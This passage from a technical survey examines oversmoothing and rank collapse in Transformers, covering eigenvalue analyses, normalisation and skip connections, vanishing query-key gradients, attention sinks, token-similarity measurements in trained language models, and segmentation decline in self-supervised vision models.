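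Any w between −1.43 and 0 has the same effect. A skip connection therefore makes oversmoothing depend on the value weights rather than always preventing it.

### The eigenvalues of the whole update

Dovonon and colleagues turned this observation into a general theorem. Their layer is X ← X + AXH, where A is the attention matrix and H combines the value matrix with the matrix that produces the layer's output. They keep A and H the same at every layer. If λ is an eigenvalue of A and μ an eigenvalue of H, each layer multiplies the corresponding component of X by 1 + λμ. After many layers, the pair with the largest |1 + λμ| determines what the tokens look like.

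Apart from ties, the dominant pair contains either the largest or the smallest eigenvalue of A. If it contains the largest, which is always 1, all the tokens approach the same vector, up to a common scale. If it contains the smallest, the tokens stay different in size and can point in opposite directions. Without the skip connection, the factors are λμ instead of 1 + λμ, so the dominant pair always contains the eigenvalue 1 and the tokens converge.

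The layer smooths if all the eigenvalues of H are positive, and does not if they all lie between −1 and 0. When A has only positive eigenvalues, a single positive eigenvalue of H is enough for smoothing to eventually dominate, even if hundreds of others are negative.

The theorem also shows that the token matrix normally approaches rank one even when the tokens do not converge to the same vector. Suppose the three tokens have two coordinates, with value weights −0.5 for the first and −0.3 for the second. The deviations shrink by a factor of 0.8 per layer in the first coordinate and 0.88 in the second, and the means shrink faster than either. Eventually only the second coordinate's deviations matter, and the tokens approach a single line. This happens slowly, because the second coordinate's deviations grow only 10% per layer relative to the first's, or by a factor of about 3 over 12 layers.

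Exact ties can preserve a higher rank. If both value weights are −0.5, for example, the deviations in the two coordinates shrink at the same rate, so neither dominates. Dovonon and colleagues expect such ties to be rare in learned matrices. Skip connections therefore prevent convergence to a common vector under broad conditions, but they prevent rank collapse as depth goes to infinity only in very special cases.

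The proof contains a mistake that affects its list of cases. It assumes that all the eigenvalues of A are real and cites the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which guarantees this only for the largest. For example, if three tokens are arranged in a circle and each puts 0.6 of its attention on itself, 0.3 on the next token and 0.1 on the previous one, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.4 ± 0.17i. The factor 1 + λμ still gives the growth of each part, but the fastest-growing part may correspond to neither the largest nor the smallest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are all real if the attention score between every two tokens is the same in both directions, but trained attention does not guarantee this.

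### Smoothing in trained models

To see which case applies in practice, Dovonon and colleagues trained ViT-Ti, a small vision Transformer, on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. The smoothing kind of eigenvalue dominated in 74% of cases across heads, layers and inputs. In a small BERT trained to predict masked words, it dominated in 90%. They also measured the size of the differences between tokens relative to the size of the mean. In ViT-Ti, this ratio roughly halved from the first layer to the last but did not approach zero.

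The eigenvalue counts do not predict the measured smoothing very well. Two modifications designed to counter smoothing, one by Wang and colleagues, raised the share of smoothing eigenvalues to 100% and 89%, yet both made the tokens less smooth than in the standard ViT-Ti.

One reason is that a count does not measure how strongly each layer acts. If the three-token network alternates between w = 1 and w = −0.5, half its layers smooth and half do the opposite, but these effects do not cancel. Each pair of layers multiplies the mean by 2 · 0.5 = 1 and the deviations by 1.4 · 0.8 = 1.12, so the tokens drift apart. The theorem also covers only one attention head and leaves out normalisation and feed-forward layers. With several heads, the eigenvalues of the sum are not determined by those of the separate heads. In the BERT models, the feed-forward layers seemed to influence smoothing more strongly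 than the eigenvalues of H.

Normalisation can reverse a layer's effect. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Dovonon and colleagues report that the signs of the normalisation weights influence smoothing. These weights are learned numbers that multiply each coordinate after rescaling. Their signs may matter because the weights act as part of the value matrix. For example, a value weight of −0.5 after a normalisation weight of −1 has the same effect as a value weight of 0.5 after a normalisation weight of 1.

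Smoothing does not necessarily make a model worse. Dovonon and colleagues trained versions of ViT-Ti with the eigenvalues of H restricted to between 0 and 1, which forces smoothing, or to between −1 and 0, which prevents it. At 12, 24 and 48 layers, the smoothing version matched or beat the other models in test error, while the version with negative eigenvalues was prone to overfitting. Both restrictions mostly reduced BERT's scores on a set of language-understanding tests. In a 2024 workshop abstract, Dovonon and colleagues concluded that smoothing does not harm generalisation on some tasks, but the journal abstract does not include this claim. The image result comes only from classification, so it doesn't show that smoothing is harmless for dense tasks.

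### Normalisation can keep tokens apart

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation makes no difference to rank collapse because the value matrix can absorb it. Wu and colleagues found an error in this argument. The value matrix cannot absorb normalisation, because normalisation scales each token's row of X by its own factor, while the value matrix acts on the columns.

In a model that applies attention and then rescales each token to length 1, with no skip connection or feed-forward layer, the tokens still collapse for some value matrices. If every value matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, the tokens converge exponentially to a single point for a broad class of masks and starting positions.

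With other value matrices they can stay apart, as an example with two tokens shows. Let the first token attend only to itself and the second give half its attention to each. The value matrix changes a vector (a, b) to (a, b + 2a). The repeated addition turns the first token towards (0, 1), or towards (0, −1) if its first coordinate is negative. Suppose it has settled at (0, 1) and the second token is at (−0.5, −0.87). One layer then does the following:

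- Attention averages the two tokens to (−0.25, 0.07).
- The value matrix changes the average to (−0.25, −0.43).
- Normalisation doubles the length, which gives (−0.5, −0.87) again.

The second token therefore stays at 150 degrees to the first, however many layers follow. Without normalisation, its first coordinate would halve at every layer and it too would end up at (0, 1). The 150-degree position is stable. Once the first token has settled, 42% of all starting directions for the second lead there, and nearly all the others lead to (0, 1).

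Wu and colleagues generalise this to any number of tokens with a causal mask. They prove that, with suitable weights, the same network has equilibria of every possible rank, from one to full, and that for a set of inputs with positive probability, the token representations never approach rank one. This refutes the claim that normalisation can't prevent rank collapse. It doesn't establish how often normalisation does so, because the proof uses weights chosen to produce this result, and in simulations only a relatively small region of inputs led to each equilibrium. The tokens also point in a narrow range of directions at the full-rank equilibria, so high token similarity can coexist with full rank.

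In their experiments on BERT with random weights, adding only normalisation to pure attention kept the distance from identical rows well above zero. Adding only skip connections made the distance unstable, especially in deeper layers.

### Why collapsed tokens make attention hard to train

Training could reverse a collapse by changing the queries and keys so that tokens draw on different parts of the input. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* why this may not happen. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If all the tokens are identical, the gradient for the query and key weights is zero.

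Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, which matter only when the tokens' values differ. If two tokens both have the value 2, any weighted average of them is 2. If the values are 1.99 and 2.01, moving a tenth of the attention from one to the other changes the output by only 0.002. Changing the value weights, by contrast, changes the output even when all the tokens are the same.

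For attention that starts out uniform, Noci and colleagues work out how the gradients depend on ρ, the average correlation between tokens, which is close to token similarity when the tokens have similar lengths. For n tokens,

squared gradient for queries ∝ (1 − ρ)²

squared gradient for values ∝ 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 therefore cuts the size of the query gradient to a tenth. With 100 tokens, it also makes the value gradient about 9.5 times larger. The key gradient behaves like the query gradient. Doubling the length of the token vectors multiplies the query gradient by eight but the value gradient only by two. Normalisation controls this difference by fixing the length of the vectors that enter attention.

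A rank-one token matrix is not enough to make the gradient of the queries and keys vanish. Noci and colleagues prove that it vanishes when all tokens are identical, although their discussion suggests that any rank-one matrix would do. Their formula depends on how far the tokens vary around their mean, so a rank-one matrix whose tokens differ in size or sign, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), would still leave the queries and keys with a gradient.

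### Scaling the branches with depth

Noci and colleagues also calculated how fast tokens become alike in a network with skip connections and random weights. They assume uniform attention, linear feed-forward layers and no normalisation. The assumption of uniform attention becomes exact as the key dimension goes to infinity, and simulations with about 512 dimensions agreed well with the theory.

If 128 tokens have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, their total squared length is 128, of which 1 belongs to the mean and 127 to the deviations from it. Uniform attention adds the same vector to every token, so it doesn't change the deviations. This vector is on average as long as the mean token but points in a random direction, so adding it doubles the mean's expected squared length. The feed-forward layers enlarge both parts by the same factor. Leaving out that factor, the mean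 part grows from 1 to 128 after 7 layers, where ρ is 0.5, and to 4,096 after 12 layers, where ρ is 0.97.

Skip connections therefore slow the collapse but do not stop it, and ρ approaches 1 as the depth increases. To prevent this, Noci and colleagues multiply the output of each attention and feed-forward branch by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, before adding it to the skip path. Each layer then multiplies the mean's squared length by only 1 + 1/L, so L layers multiply it by (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which never exceeds e (about 2.72). In the example, ρ stays near 0.01 whether the network has 12 layers or 1,000.

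Pre-LN, which normalises only the input to each branch, has a similar but weaker effect. As the vectors on the skip path grow, a branch output of fixed size changes them less and less. Repeating the calculation for 12 attention layers with pre-LN gives a ρ of about 0.79 instead of 0.97. This agrees with simulations by Noci and colleagues, in which pre-LN slowed the rise in correlation with unscaled branches but made little difference with scaled ones.

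Input length also matters in the same random networks. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) distinguishes collapse with depth from what it calls rank collapse in width, which Nait Saada and colleagues identified in 2024. Collapse in width occurs within a single attention layer as the context grows, so scaling by the number of layers does not address its cause.

Noci and colleagues tested their theory by training a Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers to translate German into English. They used plain gradient descent, which usually trains Transformers poorly because it applies the same step size to all weights. The score below is BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

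| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, post-LN | 31.36 |
| Plain gradient descent, scaled branches, no normalisation | 32.79 |
| The same, with larger attention scores | 35.69 |
| Adam, post-LN | 35.39 |
| Adam, pre-LN | 35.10 |

Multiplying the attention scores by a constant enlarges the gradients for queries and keys, and accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. The results fit the view that weak query and key gradients hinder training. They give less support to the idea that scaling remedies collapse, since scaling the branches and removing normalisation together added only 1.4 points.

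### Feed-forward blocks and the placement of normalisation

The factor 1/√L also appears in *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026), but for a different kind of rank. The paper studies networks of feed-forward blocks without attention, mostly before training. Its main quantity is the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in each input coordinate affects each output coordinate. When this rank is high, changes in many directions pass through the network, and gradients can pass back in as many directions.

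Everett's results concern how well a deep network can transmit gradients. They apply to rank collapse among tokens only by analogy, because the rank of the Jacobian does not measure how similar the tokens are. For example, a network that adds the same huge vector to every token passes every small change through intact, so its Jacobian has full rank, but its output tokens all point in nearly the same direction.

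In these networks each feed-forward branch loses some rank, while the skip connection carries every direction past it. When Everett put a skip connection around every fourth block only, the rank fell over each group of blocks and rose again at the skip. How much survives depends on the strength of the branch relative to the skip, and the placement of normalisation controls this ratio:

- Post-LN rescales the vector after each addition, so the ratio stays the same at every depth. With standard random weights it is about 0.71. Independent contributions from 384 blocks add up to 0.71 · √384, or about 14 times the skip path, which is also what Everett measured. The rank collapses.
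- Pre-LN lets the vector on the skip path grow roughly with the square root of the depth. The ratio falls accordingly, and the accumulated branches reached only 2.4 times the skip path after 384 blocks. The rank levels off at a moderate value.

Everett tested an alternative explanation for the collapse, that normalisation itself deletes a direction from the gradient each time. The test kept the rescaling in the forward pass but blocked the part of the gradient that removes the direction. The rank collapsed just the same, and the deleted directions accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank.

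Karagodin, Ge and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for attention in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* by modelling tokens as particles on a sphere. They find that normalisation regulates how fast the particles move, so its placement affects how tokens cluster.

If the branches are so weak that nearly everything travels along the skip path, the blocks barely build on one another's results, and the network behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one. Everett cites a proof by Alman and Song (2025) that with small weights, a network with skip connections may keep its token rank and yet be equivalent to a single attention layer. Similarly, the tokens in the three-token example remain distinct mainly because the network barely changes them. Twelve layers with w = 0.01 multiply the mean by 1.127 and the deviations by 1.049, whereas one layer with w = 0.12 multiplies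 them by 1.12 and 1.048.

This may be why, as Everett notes, many of the largest language models leave their branches unscaled. Pre-LN still weakens the later layers relative to the skip path, which could explain why removing a deep layer from such a model often reduces its performance only slightly.

### What the starting point says about the trained network

Rank at initialisation can predict whether a network will train. Everett trained networks with many combinations of depth and weight size on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The pre-LN networks kept a Jacobian rank above 20% of the width, and all trained. Accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing in post-LN networks whose rank fell to 1 or 2% of the width. Less severe collapse lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

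But a collapse of the representations themselves did not have this effect. If each feed-forward branch has only one weight matrix and an activation function whose average output is positive, every layer adds a similar vector to every input. The vectors of different inputs then become nearly parallel, and because a feed-forward layer treats each token separately, the same should happen to the tokens of one input. Everett compared such networks with ordinary ones that have two matrices per branch. With pre-LN, their best accuracies were within one percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000, even though the representations in the single-matrix networks started with a rank of about two. The task is easy, and a harder one might reveal a disadvantage, but the result shows that training can succeed from a badly collapsed start if gradients still propagate.

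Attention makes recovery from rank collapse harder because the query and key gradients are weak. If the tokens are still distinct in the first layers, those layers receive a useful gradient, and a few training steps may raise the rank in later layers. In translation experiments with post-LN, Noci and colleagues found that deeper networks started with more similar tokens and had more difficulty escaping this state.

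The calculations at initialisation do not establish how similar the tokens will be after successful training, because they rely on independent random weights and nearly uniform attention, and training changes both. In the ViT-Ti models of Dovonon and colleagues, the amount of smoothing in the last layer stayed fairly stable during training, except in the version with negative eigenvalues. Such stability can't be assumed, however. In the BERT experiments of Wu and colleagues, normalisation alone kept tokens apart when the weights were random, but with trained weights it did so only in combination with the other components, such as skip connections.

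## Token similarity and rank measured in trained models

According to the proofs, a trained Transformer can end with similar or distinct tokens, depending on its weights, so we need measurements to know what happens in practice. Liu and colleagues gave 100 passages of Wikipedia text to each model in five families of language models (GPT2, Bloom and three generations of Qwen) and computed the mean cosine similarity between the tokens of a passage after every layer.

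In GPT2, the smallest model of its family, the similarity between tokens rose with depth until it was close to 1 for nearly all pairs. It also rose in Qwen3-0.6B, but not as far. In the largest models tested from these two families, GPT2-xl and Qwen3-32B, similarity either stayed moderate throughout or rose early and then gradually declined. The pattern was the same for three other kinds of text, including medical questions and film reviews.

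Liu and colleagues compared models using the rank correlation between layer number and mean token similarity, which is 1 if similarity rises at every layer and −1 if it falls at every layer. This correlation measures how consistently similarity rises or falls, but not how high it is. A model whose similarity rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.21 scores 1, while one whose similarity falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.84 scores −1, even though the second model's tokens are far more alike at every layer.

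Liu and colleagues also computed the average similarity over the last few layers, which, unlike the rank correlation, measures how similar the tokens are. The larger models again had less similar tokens, but the difference was less pronounced. They preferred the rank correlation because it showed the trend more clearly. The average is a better guide to whether tokens are still distinct at the output, and it supports a weaker version of the claim.

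### Model size and training time

Models in the same family also differ in the dimension of their vectors, which is 768 in GPT2 and 1,600 in GPT2-xl. Random vectors get closer to perpendicular as the dimension grows. Liu and colleagues estimate in an appendix that adding random coordinates to make up this difference would divide the cosine by about 832. But their estimate assumes that the original vectors have norm 1 while each new coordinate has size about 1, so the new coordinates would far outweigh the original ones. If the new coordinates are about as large as the old ones, the cosine falls only to 768/1,600, or 48%, of its former value. That would still reduce a cosine of 0.98 to 0.47, so the difference in dimension could explain a good part of the gap between the two models.

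Liu and colleagues ruled out this explanation by training four GPT2-like models that differed only in the width of the feed-forward layers. The wider models again showed a smaller rise in similarity. The runs were short, at one billion tokens each, or about 1,900 update steps.

The short training run matters because they found that the trend changed during training in Olmo-3 7B, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from the whole of its training. Similarity rose most strongly with depth at initialisation. The rise weakened as training went on, and in the finished model similarity fell with depth. The strong initial trend agrees with the calculations for random weights, in which tokens become alike unless something scales the branches down. Its reversal shows that ordinary next-word training can undo the trend without any special loss. In the controlled experiment, wider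 models may therefore have learned faster and moved further from their starting point in 1,900 steps, in which case the gap might narrow with longer training.

Training Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, did not have the same effect. The distilled models showed much the same trends as ordinary Qwen2.5 models. This result led Liu and colleagues to try adding a loss that directly pushes tokens apart.

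### A few coordinates can produce most of the cosine

GPT2's near-perfect similarity may involve little loss of information. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), so we can check which coordinates contribute most. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for four language models whose token vectors have 768 coordinates, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. For each model, the table shows one of the layers with the highest mean cosine.

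| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, all but three of the 768 coordinates together contribute only about 0.025 to the mean cosine similarity between tokens. Deleting those three and recomputing the cosine would give a somewhat larger number, because the vectors would also be shorter. The coordinates that contribute most have means far from zero. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

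These coordinates also control which pairs look similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted a single coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. They also set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosines affected the predictions much less, although the mismatch was milder in BERT. Standardising every coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity and removed the apparent decline in quality towards the last layers.

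Newer models still have this problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares cosine similarity with measures that use only how the coordinates are ordered by size, across nineteen text encoders. Deleting a few oversized coordinates confirms that they drive the difference between the two kinds of measure.

Liu and colleagues computed their similarities from the raw vectors, and their GPT2 is the 12-layer model that Timkey and van Schijndel examined. Timkey and van Schijndel paired tokens from across their sample, not only from the same passage, so their percentages do not apply exactly here. But a coordinate that is large on nearly every token raises the cosine similarity in both cases. Much of the condensation in GPT2 may therefore be an offset that tokens share in a few coordinates, while the differences between tokens remain intact in the others.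 It is an open question whether the comparison between small and large models would hold after standardisation.

### One long vector can set the rank

Rank measures have a different weakness, the very long first-token vector mentioned earlier. It hardly affects the mean cosine, since one token takes part in few of the pairs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a lower bound for its effect on the rank. Let c be the squared length of the first token divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others, and let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with it. Then the leading direction holds at least this share of the sum of squared singular values:

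σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ² ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

If the first token has length 1,000 and 1,000 other tokens each have length 1, c is 1,000 and the share is at least 99.9%, even if every other token is at right angles to the first.

They measured six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in the entropy of the squared singular values had a correlation of about −0.9. In roughly the last 15% of the layers, the other tokens' vectors grew until the first was less than ten times as long, and the entropy recovered. Measuring rank only in the middle layers of a language model would therefore show a collapse that has largely disappeared by the output.

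Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's vectors. Accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, where the entropy was lowest, while next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. A low measured rank in the middle layers therefore does not mean that the model has lost the information a classifier needs.

The long vector may not be the whole explanation. Without it, the entropy in LLaMA3 8B was still no higher than 0.5. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give this figure in bits, and 0.5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of only about 1.4, so one direction would still dominate, perhaps the mean shared by all tokens. But they label the entropy as normalised in their plots, in which case 0.5 would be half the maximum and well short of collapse.

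### Attention sinks

The first token's large norm usually comes with an attention sink, where a head puts most of its attention on one token, often the first, whatever the text is about. That token's value vector tends to be close to zero, so the head outputs almost nothing and the skip connection carries each token forward nearly unchanged.

An attention sink limits mixing in the example of three tokens with the numbers 3, 2 and 1. The skip connection and the value weight of 1 stay the same, but a fourth token with value 0 is added in front. Each of the three tokens puts 90% of its attention on the fourth and divides the remaining 10% in the old proportions. The attention outputs shrink to 0.24, 0.2 and 0.16, so the layer produces 3.24, 2.2 and 1.16 instead of 5.4, 4 and 2.6. After ten such layers, the largest gap between the three tokens is still 0.57 times their mean, compared with 0.03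 without the sink.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn sinks because sinks limit this mixing. They derive an upper bound on how strongly a change in one input token can affect another token at the output. To compute the bound, they multiply the attention weights along each route through the layers from the one token to the other, then add up these products. Attention to the first token leaves less weight for the other routes. Since deeper models and longer texts have more routes, they predict more sinks in both.

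The prediction about size holds in the Llama 3.1 family. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average over 170 texts. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. To test the effect of text length, they trained models of about 120 million parameters, each on five billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on passages of 128 tokens and became common as the passages grew longer, while all the models reached a similar loss. This is stronger evidence than the Llama comparison because only the passage length varied.

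In a direct test of mixing in Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare had a fairly contained effect across the layers when the usual beginning-of-text token was present. Without that token, the effect spread much further. The tokens in the last layer were also closer to their mean without it, and this difference grew with prompt length.

However, the extra mixing in Gemma when that token is removed may partly reflect general damage to the model. In one of Barbero and colleagues' small models, which had always seen a beginning token in training, removing it cut the share of sink heads from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which left the model barely working. Their measure of mixing, distance from the mean, also depends on scale, and a single token vector with a large norm can inflate it.

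Sinks also serve a purpose unrelated to oversmoothing, which is to let a head do nothing when the pattern it responds to is absent. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. Softmax forces the head's attention weights to sum to one, so the head needs a sink to take that weight when there is no apostrophe.

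Attention sinks also arise differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to three parts working together: a constant added to every query, the first feed-forward layer's response to the first token's position vector, and the key matrices. That response is very large in a few coordinates. In the middle and later layers, tokens gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Zeroing the three columns of each key matrix that read the largest of those coordinates reduced this to 37%, and replacing the first position vector with the second reduced it to 2%. But each of the three parts is missing from some other architecture that still has sinks. The paper also cites reports of architectures with little or no sink, so Transformers evidently don't need one.

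Long vectors and sinks can also change independently. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened on the long vector in LLaMA3 8B, the sinks disappeared too. But *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the largest activations shrank and the sink did not, and recommends measuring the two separately.

### Learned attention compared with uniform attention

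If sparse attention protects tokens from becoming alike, replacing it with uniform attention should raise their similarity. Súkeník and colleagues tested this in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT2-XL. For each head they computed the mean cosine similarity between tokens in four situations:

- before the head acts
- after adding the head's output, with every token attending only to itself
- after adding the head's output with the attention the model learned
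- after adding the head's output with attention spread evenly over the token itself and all earlier ones

They enlarged each head's output to the size of the whole layer's update, since a single head would otherwise change little. In LLaMA3-8B, the value transformation alone made the tokens less alike. The learned attention more than cancelled this, leaving similarity slightly higher than at the start. Uniform attention raised similarity considerably more. The results were similar in the other models and for both ordinary text and code, although the gap was smaller in GPT2-XL.

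A theorem by Súkeník and colleagues explains why some heads behave differently. It gives conditions on the value transformation under which similarity must rise or fall as attention shifts gradually from each token attending only to itself to each attending equally to all tokens. In the simplest case, the head multiplies every vector by a number w and the skip connection has strength 1. Similarity then rises if w is positive and falls if w is between −1 and 0, which matches the earlier example where a value weight of −0.5 kept tokens apart. About half of the heads in the trained models met the general condition for rising similarity, few met the condition for falling similarity, and the theorem makes no prediction for the rest.

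So value matrices that would make dense attention harmless are possible, but trained models rarely have them. The experiment is limited because it changes only one head at one layer. The feed-forward layer that follows might undo some of the increase, and a model trained with uniform attention from the start might learn different value matrices.

Besides sinks, the other common way for a head to avoid mixing tokens is diagonal attention, in which each token attends to itself. A diagonal head passes no information between tokens, but it still changes each of them, much as a feed-forward layer does. Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B put at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal.

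They explain that sinks are more common because they require smaller weights. A sink only needs every query to match the same key, whereas diagonal attention needs each query to match its own key and no other, which takes a separate direction for each token. With 100 token vectors at right angles to one another, the singular values of the combined query-key matrix must have a sum ten times as large for diagonal attention as for a sink. Training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the sink. They also trained single blocks to copy the preceding token at some positions and leave the others unmixed. Beyond 100 tokens, the size of the weights required for the diagonal solution grew almost in proportion to the length of the text, while the size required for the sink hardly grew.

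According to this account, attention sinks are a simple way to switch off a head, and they also prevent smoothing. This does not establish that sinks form because they prevent smoothing, since training on any task that leaves some heads unused would also favour sinks.

### Segmentation accuracy that falls during training

In 2021 and 2022, researchers trying to make vision Transformers deeper reported that the representations of image patches grow more alike with depth. Much of that work concerned image classifiers. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked performance on dense tasks, a stricter test, throughout training.

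One study evaluated sixteen self-supervised methods, using a checkpoint from every ten epochs (passes through the training images). The main test used a linear classifier, trained on top of the frozen network, to assign a category to each patch. The score was mIoU, which is the area of overlap between a category's predicted and true regions divided by the area of their union, averaged over categories. In all sixteen methods, the score peaked before the end of training and then declined, while the training loss converged and image classification kept improving. DINOv3, a later and larger image model, had a similar decline in its patch representations.

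The table shows scores for seven of the methods on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The last column gives the score of an earlier checkpoint that Dai and colleagues picked without using labels, so the true peak may be higher.

| Method | Training objective | Network | mIoU at the end | mIoU, earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Contrastive | ViT-Small | 5.9 | 42.0 |
| DINO | Self-distillation | ViT-Small | 45.8 | 56.3 |
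| BYOL | Self-distillation | ResNet-50 | 45.4 | 51.1 |
| SwAV | Clustering | ResNet-50 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| iBOT | Self-distillation and latent reconstruction | ViT-Small | 64.4 | 66.8 |
| I-JEPA | Latent reconstruction | ViT-Base | 52.6 | 59.3 |
| MAE | Pixel reconstruction | ViT-Small | 47.9 | 48.9 |

Masked reconstruction did not prevent the decline. MAE lost little, but I-JEPA lost more than BYOL, which has no masked prediction at all.

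Overfitting is an unlikely cause. Dai and colleagues trained and evaluated DINO on the same COCO photographs, and the score still fell 4 points from its peak.

Attention can't be the only cause either, because nine of the sixteen networks were ResNet-50s, which are convolutional and have no attention layers. The ResNets did lose less than the Transformers. Picking an earlier checkpoint gained the ResNets an average of 1.2 points across all four test datasets, compared with 5.3 points for the seven Transformers, or 3.1 without MoCo v3. Attention may therefore worsen the decline, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two groups also used different training methods.

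### Two causes and a measure for them

Dai and colleagues start from a simple classifier that assigns each patch to the category with the nearest centre. It works well if the patches of a category lie close together compared with the distance to the next category, and if the vectors use many dimensions. They combine both conditions in a score called DSE (dense representation structure estimator):

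DSE = M_inter − M_intra + λ · M_dim

To compute it without labels, they cluster the patches of a batch of images with k-means. M_inter is the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster. M_intra is the average radius of a cluster, which they estimate from the singular values of its centred patches. They use a radius for the whole cluster because checking individual patches would always give an estimated accuracy of 100%, since k-means assigns every patch to its nearest centre. M_dim is the effective rank, in its entropy form, of patches drawn from different images, and λ puts it on the same scale as the other terms.

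These components distinguish two ways segmentation can get worse. In MoCo v3, the effective rank of the patch vectors fell, which is a dimensional collapse. In DINO, at around 300 epochs, distances within and between clusters both shrank, but those between clusters shrank faster, so the categories became harder to tell apart.

Neither finding measures oversmoothing, because both concern changes across images. If training made all the patches of each photograph identical but kept the photographs distinct, segmentation would be impossible. Yet k-means could sort the patches by photograph into tight, well-separated clusters, and patches drawn from different photographs could still have a high effective rank, so DSE might even rise. The study establishes that patch vectors get worse in long training and that two kinds of change across images accompany this, but it does not establish how much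 the patches within one image converge.

DSE tracks segmentation moderately well. Dai and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how DSE and mIoU rank each method's checkpoints. The average τ was 0.57, which means that DSE puts about 79% of pairs of checkpoints in the same order as mIoU. Effective rank alone reached only 0.24, or 62% of pairs, when they computed it from patches. When they computed it from whole images, as is usual, it correlated slightly negatively with segmentation. A higher effective rank is therefore a poor guide to the quality of patches.

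The agreement also varied a lot between methods. It was about 0.9 for SwAV, between 0.21 and 0.46 for MAE, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for DINO on three of the four datasets. The DINO result weakens the explanation of DINO's decline, which relies on the components of the same score.

DSE's practical use is to choose a checkpoint. The procedure finds checkpoints whose score is a local maximum and keeps the three highest as candidates. This raised mIoU by an average of 3.0 points over the last checkpoint, compared with 3.6 for selection with labelled test data, and took about 1% of the computing time. Selecting by training loss lowered mIoU by a point. Much of the average gain from DSE comes from MoCo v3, without which it is 2.0 points. The median gain over all methods and datasets is about 0.75 points.

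Dai and colleagues also added DSE to the training loss to reward the network for a high score. They continued training iBOT and I-JEPA from their best checkpoints, with and without this term, for ten epochs, which is a short trial for a problem that develops over hundreds. With the term, segmentation, which had been declining, improved by about a point or less.

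## Experiments that change the architecture

If smoothing limits a Transformer's accuracy, a change that keeps its tokens distinct should raise accuracy, and the gain should grow with the number of layers. Researchers proposed several such changes in 2022 and 2023, and most raised accuracy. In 2026, however, a change that made the tokens of image classifiers more alike raised accuracy by about as much.

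### Five changes meant to keep tokens apart

Wang and colleagues followed their low-pass theorem with two remedies. The first, AttnScale, splits the attention matrix A into uniform averaging and a remainder, and rescales the remainder:

Â = U + (1 + ω)(A − U), where every entry of U is 1/n

Each head learns its own ω, starting from zero. In the example of three tokens with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, attention without a skip connection gives 2.4, 2 and 1.6. With ω = 1 it gives 2.8, 2 and 1.2. The second remedy, FeatScale, splits the attention output into the mean over tokens and the deviations from that mean, then multiplies each part by learned factors, one per coordinate.

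*Centered Self-Attention Layers* (Ali, Galanti and Wolf, 2023) subtracted 1/n from every attention weight, so that each token's weights sum to zero instead of one. In the example, the attention outputs become 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the skip connection turns them into 3.4, 2 and 0.6. The tokens move apart while their mean stays at 2. But if the value weight is −0.5 instead of 1, the layer gives 2.8, 2 and 1.2, and the tokens move together. In simulations of untrained networks with up to 2,000 layers, centring stopped the token matrix from falling to rank one. However, the value matrices were either the identity or filled with random positive numbers, so the simulations did not test the case in which centring smooths.

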